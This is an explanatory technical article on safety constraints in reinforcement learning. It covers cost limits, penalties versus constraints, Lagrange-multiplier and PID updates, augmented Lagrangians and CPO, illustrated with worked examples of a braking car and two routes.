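# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning and the handling of newly appearing hazards

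## What a safety constraint is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, makes a series of decisions and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to stay within limits on harm. Much of the research uses simulated robots and vehicles, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also lists healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models as applications.

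### Agent, reward and return

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 10 m/s. Every 0.1 s, its control program decides how hard to accelerate or brake, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s each second. At full braking, the car takes 2 s, or 20 decisions, to stop. It travels 10 m in that time, since its average speed while braking is 5 m/s.

The control program is the agent. At each step it observes a state, which consists of the facts that affect what happens next, here the car's speed and the distance to whatever lies ahead. It then picks an action, such as braking at 3 m/s². The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which may include chance, such as braking in 70% of cases and coasting in the rest. After each action the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task, such as one point for every metre the car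 covers. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) write s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J_R(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The expectation accounts for any randomness in the road, the other traffic and the policy. Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has reason to look. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

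Learning starts from a poor policy, often close to random. The agent tries actions, observes the return, and shifts towards the actions that gave higher returns. This is a problem for a car, because an agent that learns only from its own experience has to brake too late a few times to learn the consequences.

### A separate signal for harm

A reward for distance covered does little to keep the car off a parked lorry; a crash merely costs it the metres it would have driven afterwards. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a cost, a number separate from reward that counts harm. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the default cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 for any other step. The expected total cost of a policy, J_C, has the same form as the return,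 with costs in place of rewards. The designer then sets a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues used one cost in their experiments. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and the limit d was 25, so the robot could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact and still comply. Whether 2.5% is a small amount depends on how much the machine does. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements.

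### Why not simply fine the agent?

The obvious alternative to a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each contact and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by accepting some collisions than by avoiding them. With a limit, the designer specifies how many collisions are acceptable, and the algorithm finds the trade-off between trips and collisions that meets it.

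Ray and colleagues object that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, so the designer has to guess. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns to cause harm, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. The range of penalties that work can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a test of fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

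Sometimes no fixed penalty coefficient gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example: minimise cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = 30°, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x for a fixed coefficient c. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range and never at 30°. Any c below 1 gives x = 90°, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0°, which is far more cautious than necessary.

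They also complain that penalties weaken accountability. Raising a cost limit from 25 to 50 is a visible decision that someone can contest, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

There is a good case for using penalties, at least where the requirement is that a failure should never happen. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that for deterministic systems there is a finite penalty that yields a policy that is both safe and the best of the safe ones, and that any larger penalty does so too. A scheme from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) illustrates the reasoning. An agent that fails stays in the failed state permanently and receives a fixed penalty at every step from then on. The penalty has to be large enough that even the least rewarding safe future has a higher return than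 the most rewarding future that ends in failure.

The car earns at most one point per step, and nothing if it stands still forever. Once a crash has become unavoidable, it happens within 20 steps, in which the car can collect at most 18.2 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A penalty of more than about 0.22 points per step after the crash outweighs those points, which makes crashing worse than standing still. With γ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 7.2 points per step, because the steps after the crash are discounted more heavily.

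A very large penalty works in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can spoil exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. They recommend the smallest penalty that suffices, although they add that one often cannot compute it. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) let the agent estimate a penalty from its own predictions of return while it learns. In their analysis, the necessary penalty grows with the number of steps a task can take and shrinks as actions give more control over the outcome. They also criticize the constraint approach because somebody has to write the cost function, which can be as hard as writing a reward. Ray and colleagues concede that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, but they argue that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling a widget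 does not.

The reply is weaker when the limit allows some harm on average. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with one state and two actions. The first action loses a point of reward and adds a point to a second quantity, whose average must be at least 0.5. The second action does neither. The best policy takes the first action exactly half the time. If the designer instead adds the second quantity to the reward with a fixed weight, the agent never takes the first action when the weight is below 1 and always takes it when the weight is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so maximizing the reward may not produce the right policy.

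Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids this problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that such a penalty has exactly the same best policies as the constrained problem once the penalty factor is large enough, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues work on the idea. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism. Because these penalties need a stated limit, they are a way of solving the constrained problem. The dispute is therefore about fixed penalties per unit of harm, which can express "never" but in general cannot express "at most 25 on average".

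### Average, probability, every step

"At most 25 on average" is an expected-cost constraint, the most common kind in the field. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates limits on a running total with an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. If the limit applied only to average energy use, the car could meet it by using half its battery on one trip and running out of charge on the next.

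A chance constraint limits a probability. It might require that no more than 1% of runs have a total cost above 25, or that no more than 1% contain any contact. A state-wise constraint has to hold at every step, as a speed limit does. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations, some requiring the limit to hold only in expectation and others with probability 1. Stricter formulations are usually safer but earn less reward.

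These kinds of constraint are related. The probability of at least one contact in a run can never exceed the expected number of contact steps, so an expected-cost limit of 0.01 also guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain a contact. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A designer can also turn a limit on the total cost into a state-wise limit by telling the agent how much of its budget remains and requiring that no step's cost exceed that amount.

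A state-wise constraint can still be too weak if it refers only to the present. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s with a stationary lorry 9 m ahead. The rule "no contact at this step" holds, yet even with full braking the car will hit the lorry at about 3.2 m/s. It has passed the point of no return, the boundary beyond which no available action can prevent the violation. Massiani and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for all time. In this example, those are the states in which the gap in metres is greater than the speed squared divided by 10. A constraint that keeps the car inside that set is far more useful than one that only forbids contact, but it requires knowing the set, which is hard to compute for most systems.

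### Two policies with the same average

How much an expected-cost limit leaves open becomes clear with two policies, each of which completes 40 runs of 1,000 steps. The grazing policy touches an obstacle for 25 steps in every run. The pinned policy stays clear in 39 runs and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one against the obstacle. Both have an average cost of 25, so both meet a limit of 25. If the 40 runs reflect the true frequencies, other constraints separate the two:

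| Constraint | Grazing policy | Pinned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| At most 1% of runs cost more than 25 | Met (0%) | Broken (2.5%) |
| Average cost of the worst half of runs at most 25 | Met (25) | Broken (50) |
| At most 5% of runs contain any contact | Broken (100%) | Met (2.5%) |
| No contact at any step | Broken | Broken |

The fourth row favours the pinned policy. This is reasonable if the first touch does all the damage, as with a glass vase, because one bad run in 40 is better than 40 out of 40. If damage builds up with time in contact, as with a robot arm pressing on a person, the grazing policy is probably less harmful. The designer has to know which kind of harm is at stake before choosing the constraint, and the figure of 25 doesn't indicate which it is.

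Testing may not reveal the difference either. Ten test runs of the pinned policy have a 78% chance of including no bad run, in which case its measured cost is zero and it looks much safer than the other policy.

### Safety during training and after it

The costs discussed so far are those of a finished policy, but an agent that learns on a real road, unlike one in a simulator, must also avoid crashing while it trains. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by whether safety is required during training or only afterwards. Algorithms that limit total cost are mostly designed to meet the limit once learning has converged, and only encourage safety before then. Those that also guarantee safety during training typically use state-wise constraints. A third option is to learn from recorded data, so that the agent never acts in the real environment while it trains.

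To measure harm during training, Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, which is the total cost over a training run divided by its total number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode, a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode was within the limit. They acknowledged that widely fluctuating costs and steady costs can give the same rate, the same problem as with the grazing and pinned policies.

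Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a metric for this problem, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief touches at the edge of the unsafe region at least teach the agent where the edge is. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each run, find the longest unbroken series of costly steps and divide it by the length of the run.
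2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of runs that the agent collects between two updates of its policy.
3. Average over the batches, either all of them or only the worst share.

If the grazing policy's 25 contact steps come in one stretch, it scores 0.025. The pinned policy scores 1.0 if all 40 runs form one batch, but if every run is its own batch, its plain average is one fortieth, or 0.025, the same as the grazing policy's score. Averaging only the worst tenth of batches gives 0.25 for the pinned policy and 0.025 for the grazing policy. The average over the worst share of batches is therefore the more reliable measure, and batch sizes matter when comparing algorithms.

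Eckel and colleagues used a task called Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the nearer it gets to the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside the circle. Runs last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, they compared CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, with WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst runs (here, the worst half). Both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training, but in the last third EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's violations came in much longer stretches. Batch size does not explain this difference, because CPO collected ten runs per batch and WCSAC one, which should have raised CPO's EMCC.

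The finished policies rank in the opposite order. CPO's had an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit, and WCSAC's had 0.01. These are averages over three training runs of each algorithm, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they illustrate that safety during training and safety afterwards are different requirements.

A low EMCC can also mislead. Another algorithm in the comparison had the lowest value on that level late in training, 0.19, because it had stopped exploring and settled on a short route straight through the forbidden region, at an average cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the metric alongside the cost curve. EMCC also doesn't measure how bad a single step is. A car that hits a wall at full speed and ends its run after 50 steps, with one step of contact, scores 0.02, the same as a car that brushes a kerb for 20 steps out of 1,000.

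## The Lagrange multiplier as an adjustable price on cost

If the penalty for each unit of cost is fixed, the designer has to guess the right amount before training. The most common remedy is to let the training algorithm adjust the penalty, raising it while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while the cost is below the limit. This adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It works like a price, in that the agent may incur cost but loses λ points of reward for each unit.

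### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines the return and the cost limit of the constrained problem in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

A policy over the limit pays for the excess, and a policy under the limit earns a credit for the allowance it leaves unused.

This relates to the original problem through a game in which one player picks a policy to make L large and a second player then picks λ to make L small. If the policy breaks the limit, the second player can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, raising λ cannot lower L, so the second player does best with λ = 0, and L equals the return. The first player should therefore pick the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit, which is the solution of the constrained problem.

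Training algorithms reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λd is then a constant, so maximising L means maximising the return for an altered reward, r − λc, where c is the cost of a step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do that. But the player who picks the policy now moves second, which is an advantage, so the reversed game may have a higher value than the constrained problem. This difference is called the duality gap. If it is zero, the optimal policy and the right λ form a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

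Algorithms search for the saddle point by alternating two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy, measure its cost, and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The algorithms in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) update the Lagrange multiplier after every episode, so it stays fixed between braking decisions within an episode.

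### Two routes

Suppose the car can reach its destination by two routes. The short route has a return of 10, but it runs past parked vehicles, and the car spends 40 steps too close to them at a cost of 1 per step. The long route has a return of 6 and no cost. The cost limit is 25.

If the car takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 40p. The limit allows p to be at most 25/40, or 62.5%, which gives a return of 8.5. The Lagrangian is:

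L = 6 + 4p − λ(40p − 25) = 6 + 25λ + (4 − 40λ)p

When λ is below 0.1, the last bracket is positive and the agent does best by always taking the short route, while above 0.1 it does best by always taking the long one. At exactly 0.1, every value of p gives L = 8.5. The right price is therefore 0.1, which is also the return gained for each unit added to the limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 35 would allow the short route in 87.5% of runs and raise the return by 1 point.

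Now let the algorithm find this price with a step size of 0.002. Each pass along the short route raises λ by 0.002 × 15 = 0.03, and each pass along the long route lowers it by 0.002 × 25 = 0.05. Starting from λ = 0, the agent takes the short route four times, which brings the price to 0.12. If it always picks the better route at the current price, and the short one in a tie, the next eight passes then repeat for ever:

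| Pass | λ before | Route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | Long | 0 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.07 | Short | 40 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.10 | Short | 40 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.13 | Long | 0 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.08 | Short | 40 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | Long | 0 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.06 | Short | 40 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.09 | Short | 40 | 0.12 |

The agent takes the short route in five of every eight passes (62.5%). The average cost is 25 and the average return is 8.5, the highest the limit allows. But the agent never has a policy that takes the short route 62.5% of the time. Whenever training stops, the final policy either has a cost of 40 on every run or has a return 2.5 points below the 8.5 average.

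The average cost meets the limit in the long run because λ accumulates the excess. Every unit of cost above the limit adds 0.002 to λ, and every unit below subtracts at most that much. Since λ never rises above 0.13, the total excess cannot exceed 0.13/0.002 = 65 units, however long the car drives. After 1,000 passes, the average cost is at most 0.065 above the limit.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

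In the example, the value of the agent's best response to a price λ is the larger of 10 − 15λ and 6 + 25λ. This value is lowest at λ = 0.1, where it equals 8.5. The best return under the limit is also 8.5, so the duality gap is zero.

The gap closes because the agent can mix the two routes. If it had to commit to one, the best return within the limit would be 6 and the value of the reversed game would still be 8.5, leaving a gap of 2.5. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that mixing closes the gap in constrained reinforcement learning generally. The proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. For a cost limit halfway between two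 others, the best return is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. This makes the best return a concave function of the cost limit, and a standard theorem then gives a zero gap.

The result assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The long route satisfies Slater's condition here, but no policy can when the limit is zero and costs are never negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a requirement that contact never happen.

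The policy must also be free to use any probability distribution over actions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that if a network can come within an error ε of any policy, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε. They concede that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A car with such a policy can't avoid an obstacle by swerving left half the time and right half the time, because a bell curve has a single peak, and centering it between the two directions would make driving straight at the obstacle the most likely action.

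The duality gap can also depend on how precisely the agent knows the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent knows a transition probability only to within a range. The gap is positive in this example, and it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

Finding the right price also requires the learning algorithm to come close to the best policy at every price it tries. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly at each price, the gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per price, it shrank more slowly and settled near zero. In both cases the agent learned to cross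 the safe bridge. The agent failed to learn the task when they made the policy very coarse by forcing large blocks of the grid to share one action rule.

### Why the final policy can still break the limit

When the gap is zero, the best value under the right price equals the best value under the limit, but a policy that is best under that price can still exceed the limit. At λ = 0.1, for example, always taking the short route maximises the Lagrangian just as well as the 62.5% mixture does.

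Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ties are widespread. For any fixed multiplier, at least one best policy is deterministic, but the best policy under a cost limit often has to randomise. When it does, two or more policies must tie for best at the right multiplier. Their example is an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place.

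Their solution is to train the agent to act at every price, with λ as an extra input to its policy, and then keep adjusting λ with the second update during use. They proved that the long-run average then meets the requirements with probability 1, with a small loss of return that shrinks with the step size. In the two-region task, the agent switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and on average spent exactly one third of its time there.

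For the car, this means repeating the sequence in the table indefinitely. That is acceptable if the harm averages out, as tyre wear might. It is much harder to defend when the 40 costly steps are near misses with pedestrians, because a few trips along the long route do not protect the people on the short one.

Many theoretical guarantees rely on a related idea, a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that a single drawn policy may violate the limit badly. They note that in practice people deploy the final policy without the guarantee.

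### Damping the oscillation

The car in the example switches routes instantly, but a neural network changes gradually, so it responds late to the price. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this delay when they trained the two-region agent with ordinary alternating updates. The price crossed the switching point at about update 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about update 390,000. The price kept rising in between, so the violations were larger than with a policy that takes the price λ as an input.

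Part of the delay comes from relearning predictions. Girstl and colleagues point out that a network trained to predict the total of r − λc makes predictions that depend on the current λ, so it must relearn all of them after a large change in λ. One remedy is to predict reward and cost separately and weight cost by λ only when choosing an action.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel analysed the oscillation with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The ordinary update to λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just when the cost has come back down to the limit. The policy then overshoots and becomes too cautious.

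The two-route example makes this precise. Let the probability p of taking the short route change at a rate a(4 − 40λ), where a is the learning rate, and let λ change at a rate η(40p − 25). Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

p″ = −1600aη(p − 0.625)

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If p were not limited to the range from 0 to 1, it would oscillate around 62.5% forever. In most problems, return and cost are curved functions of the policy, and the curvature can provide some damping. Here both functions are linear, so they provide no damping.

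Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running sum of past excesses, with a floor at zero. D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is essentially the ordinary one.

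In the two-route example, the proportional term supplies the missing friction by adding −1600aK_P·p′ to the equation above, which opposes the motion of p. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose the cost climbs from 10 to 20, the limit is 25, and I is zero. With K_P = 0.002 and K_D = 0.004, the proportional term contributes −0.01 and the derivative term 0.04, so the multiplier is 0.03, whereas the ordinary rule would leave it at zero.

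On Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation or overshoot in most environments with the ordinary rule. Raising its step size made the swings smaller and faster and eventually removed them, but it also reduced the return, because λ jumped between extremes and interrupted task learning. Adding the proportional term damped the swings while the return stayed high over a wide range of step sizes. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the task they show, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons.

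They also made tuning less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct Lagrange multiplier also rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 in the example of the two routes, and the old settings adjust it too slowly. They rescaled the influence of cost on each policy update to match that of reward, and learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

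*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference in performance between the PID rule and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. Steadying the price on average cost also does little to limit the worst runs. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID rule had a mean cost of 13.7 during training, but 10% of runs had a cost of 48 or more and 1% had 83 or more. The paper's own method, which gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input, had a mean cost of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero, but earned about 3% less reward.

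### Making the final policy the right one

Damping alone can't break the tie between policies at the right price. The augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1960s and 1970s, does so by making the price depend on the policy's own cost. The agent pays an effective price of

max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

where β is a positive constant. A policy that goes further over the limit pays more per unit, and one that stays well under it pays nothing.

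With β = 0.01 and λ = 0, the car's best policy is the one whose effective price is exactly 0.1. It has a cost of 35 and takes the short route in 87.5% of runs. Always taking the short route is no longer best because its cost of 40 would raise the effective price to 0.15, and never taking it isn't best because the price would then be zero. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, λ then rises by half of β times the excess, from 0 to 0.05. The next best policy has a cost of 30, and the ones after it 27.5 and 26.25. The excess halves each time, so the policy approaches the 62.5% mixture without flipping, but it stays over the limit until it gets there.

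Lu and colleagues proved that the final policy of such a procedure comes within any chosen tolerance of both the best return and the cost limit. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state, and policies of a simple form called log-linear. The bound on computation grows with the inverse sixth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64. Part of the difficulty is that the effective weight on cost changes whenever the policy does, so the agent's reward changes too.

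For neural networks there is no such proof, only experiments. Lu and colleagues tested two versions on three simulated robots that had to move fast while keeping their cost under 25, with five training runs per method. The better version had average returns of 3,202, 2,933 and 1,687, compared with 3,224, 3,010 and 1,675 for the standard Lagrangian method. Both kept their average cost under the limit on all three robots. Lu and colleagues had also removed the common heuristic of rescaling the objective by λ from the standard method, which weakened it. The gains so far are in the theory and in smoother learning curves.

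In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the same device for diffusion policies. A diffusion policy refines random noise step by step into an action, so it can represent several distinct good actions at once, such as passing an obstacle on either side. They argue that an ordinary Lagrangian guides this refinement poorly. Early in training, inaccurate cost estimates make λ fluctuate, and the refinement can end in actions with high reward and high cost. The augmented Lagrangian adds curvature near the cost limit and smooths the landscape. This curvature has the same form as the friction that Stooke and colleagues obtain from their proportional term, a constant times the outer product of the cost gradient with itself.

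### Which update rule works best?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight simulated tasks, four in which a simple robot navigates around hazards and four in which a walking or running robot must stay under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also trained policies at two cost limits with three methods: the best fixed multiplier for that limit, the ordinary update, and a PID update. With ten training runs per setting, this came to 2,480 runs.

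The results for the fixed multipliers form a frontier, a curve of the best return found at each level of cost. Its slope measures how much return is lost under a stricter limit. For the two routes, the frontier is a straight line with slope 0.1. Its shape varies widely across Spoor and colleagues' tasks. On Circle, a navigation task, return falls steeply as the cost drops below about 20, but allowing more cost than that adds little return. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. The same limit of 25 can therefore greatly reduce return in one task and have almost no effect in another.

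The table gives average return and cost over the last 5% of training for seven of the sixteen combinations of task and limit that Spoor and colleagues tested:

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | return 5.8, cost 8.5 | return 6.6, cost 9.1 | return 22.3, cost 27.5 |
| Push, 10 | return 0.9, cost 11.9 | return 0.6, cost 8.9 | return 2.0, cost 10.7 |
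| Push, 25 | return 5.0, cost 28.1 | return 4.4, cost 25.4 | return 5.5, cost 20.4 |
| Hopper, 25 | return 1,292, cost 6.3 | return 1,683, cost 24.5 | return 1,444, cost 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | return 1,980, cost 429 | return 1,683, cost 358 | return 1,713, cost 347 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | return 4,089, cost 284 | return 2,940, cost 315 | return 3,366, cost 387 |
| Ant, 25 | return −2,602, cost 0.5 | return 3,387, cost 27.8 | return 3,332, cost 18.6 |

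No method was best at every limit. On Push and Hopper, the ordinary update had the highest return within the stricter limit, and the PID update had the highest return within the looser one. Across all sixteen combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update came first seven times, the PID update six times and the fixed multiplier twice. In the remaining combination, Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The ordinary update's average cost exceeded the limit in four cases, by at most 2.75, compared with seven cases for each of the other methods.

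This is weak evidence against PID control in general. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with the derivative term, which anticipates violations, set to zero. The step sizes also differed greatly (0.035 for the ordinary update and 0.0001 for the PID update's integral term), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proportional term. Many of the differences in return are small relative to the variation between training runs. On Push with a limit of 25, for instance, the returns were 4.4 and 5.5, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.8.

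The study makes a stronger case against testing at a single limit. On the four navigation tasks, the PID update came first on three at a limit of 25, but the ordinary update came first on three at a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two limits per task, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flat. Because individual runs often exceed a limit that the average meets, they also ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the real one.

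Neither study covers every alternative to these rules. Trust-region methods limit how much each update can change the policy, and some newer methods adjust the multiplier based on early warnings rather than past violations.

### When the price removes its own evidence

A multiplier that works well makes violations rare, which can cause trouble for an agent that learns from stored experience. *Hazard Compression*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes this problem in generative replay, a technique that speeds up learning by training a diffusion model on the agent's past experience and using it to generate synthetic experience. As the multiplier suppresses violations, hazardous situations disappear from the stored data. When the diffusion model is next trained on that data, it loses the ability to generate those situations.

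The paper measures how faithfully the diffusion model reproduces hazards. Under a Lagrangian penalty, the score fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. Keeping a separate store of rare hazardous events and including them in each retraining raised it to 8.6%. On a running task with a speed limit, the same method cut violations by 99.8%.

In a second task, the multiplier kept growing because of integral windup, in which a controller goes on accumulating error while the system is slow to respond. If the car in the two-route example took ten more passes to react after λ reached 0.1, λ would climb to 0.4, and it would take six passes along the long route to bring λ back down. In the paper's task, raising λ gradually at the start and capping the size of learning updates recovered 99.6% of an unconstrained agent's reward, with 76% less cost. The hazard measure had stayed high throughout, so the runaway λ pointed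 to a control problem rather than forgetting, which a low hazard measure would indicate. The results come from one replay system and two tasks, but forgetting could affect any learner that retrains only on its recent, mostly safe experience.

### Multipliers in language-model training

The same method applies to language models, whose actions are words. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues asked people to judge the helpfulness and the harmlessness of answers separately. They trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, and used a multiplier to adjust the balance between them during fine-tuning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that also take images as input. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) reports that alternating updates to the model and the multiplier often fail to converge for language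 models too, and proposes optimising the model for each value of the multiplier before changing it. Augmented Lagrangians might also help, but Lu and colleagues (2026) tested theirs only on small grid worlds and simulated robots.

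## Policy updates that limit the change in cost

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after a policy exceeds its cost limit, whereas trust-region methods try to keep the policy from exceeding it. Before each update, they predict how the cost will change and choose the update that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. They also limit how much the policy can change in each update, because the prediction is reliable only for small changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, the best-known method of this kind.

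### How CPO chooses an update

CPO predicts cost from advantages. The cost advantage of an action is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes that action once and otherwise follows its current policy. For a new policy π′ and the current policy π, the following holds exactly:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (average cost advantage of the actions π′ takes) / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that π′ visits, which are unknown until the agent runs π′. CPO uses the states that π visited instead.

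This can make the prediction miss a crash. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and its current policy starts full braking 12 m from a parked lorry, which leaves 2 m to spare. Coasting for one more step of 0.1 s takes 1 m, so the car still stops in time, and the cost advantage of that step is zero. A new policy that coasts for three more steps starts braking at 9 m and hits the lorry. The prediction misses this because the old policy never reached 11 m at full speed, so the data contain no decisions from there. If the policy changes only slightly, several late steps in a row remain unlikely, and the prediction is close.

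Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of experience, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the paper's experiments. From this, estimate the excess c = J_C − d, the gradient g of the return and the gradient b of the cost. The gradients describe how return and cost respond to small changes in the network's parameters.
2. Set a bound δ on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a choice between two routes, going from 50% to 57% is a divergence of about 0.01.
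3. Find the parameter change Δ that maximises gᵀΔ, subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The first condition is a linear model of the cost limit. The second approximates the bound on the divergence, and the matrix H holds its curvature.
4. Check the proposed change against the less simplified estimates of cost and divergence. If it fails, shorten it and check again. This is a backtracking line search.
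5. If no change within the bound can meet the linear cost limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest. Then run the line search on that step too.

The solution to the problem in step 3 always has the form Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, so only λ and κ are unknown, even though a network has thousands of parameters or more. With a single cost limit, there is a formula for both. κ sets the length of the step, and λ is again the weight on cost. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, whereas the multiplier methods adjust it gradually.

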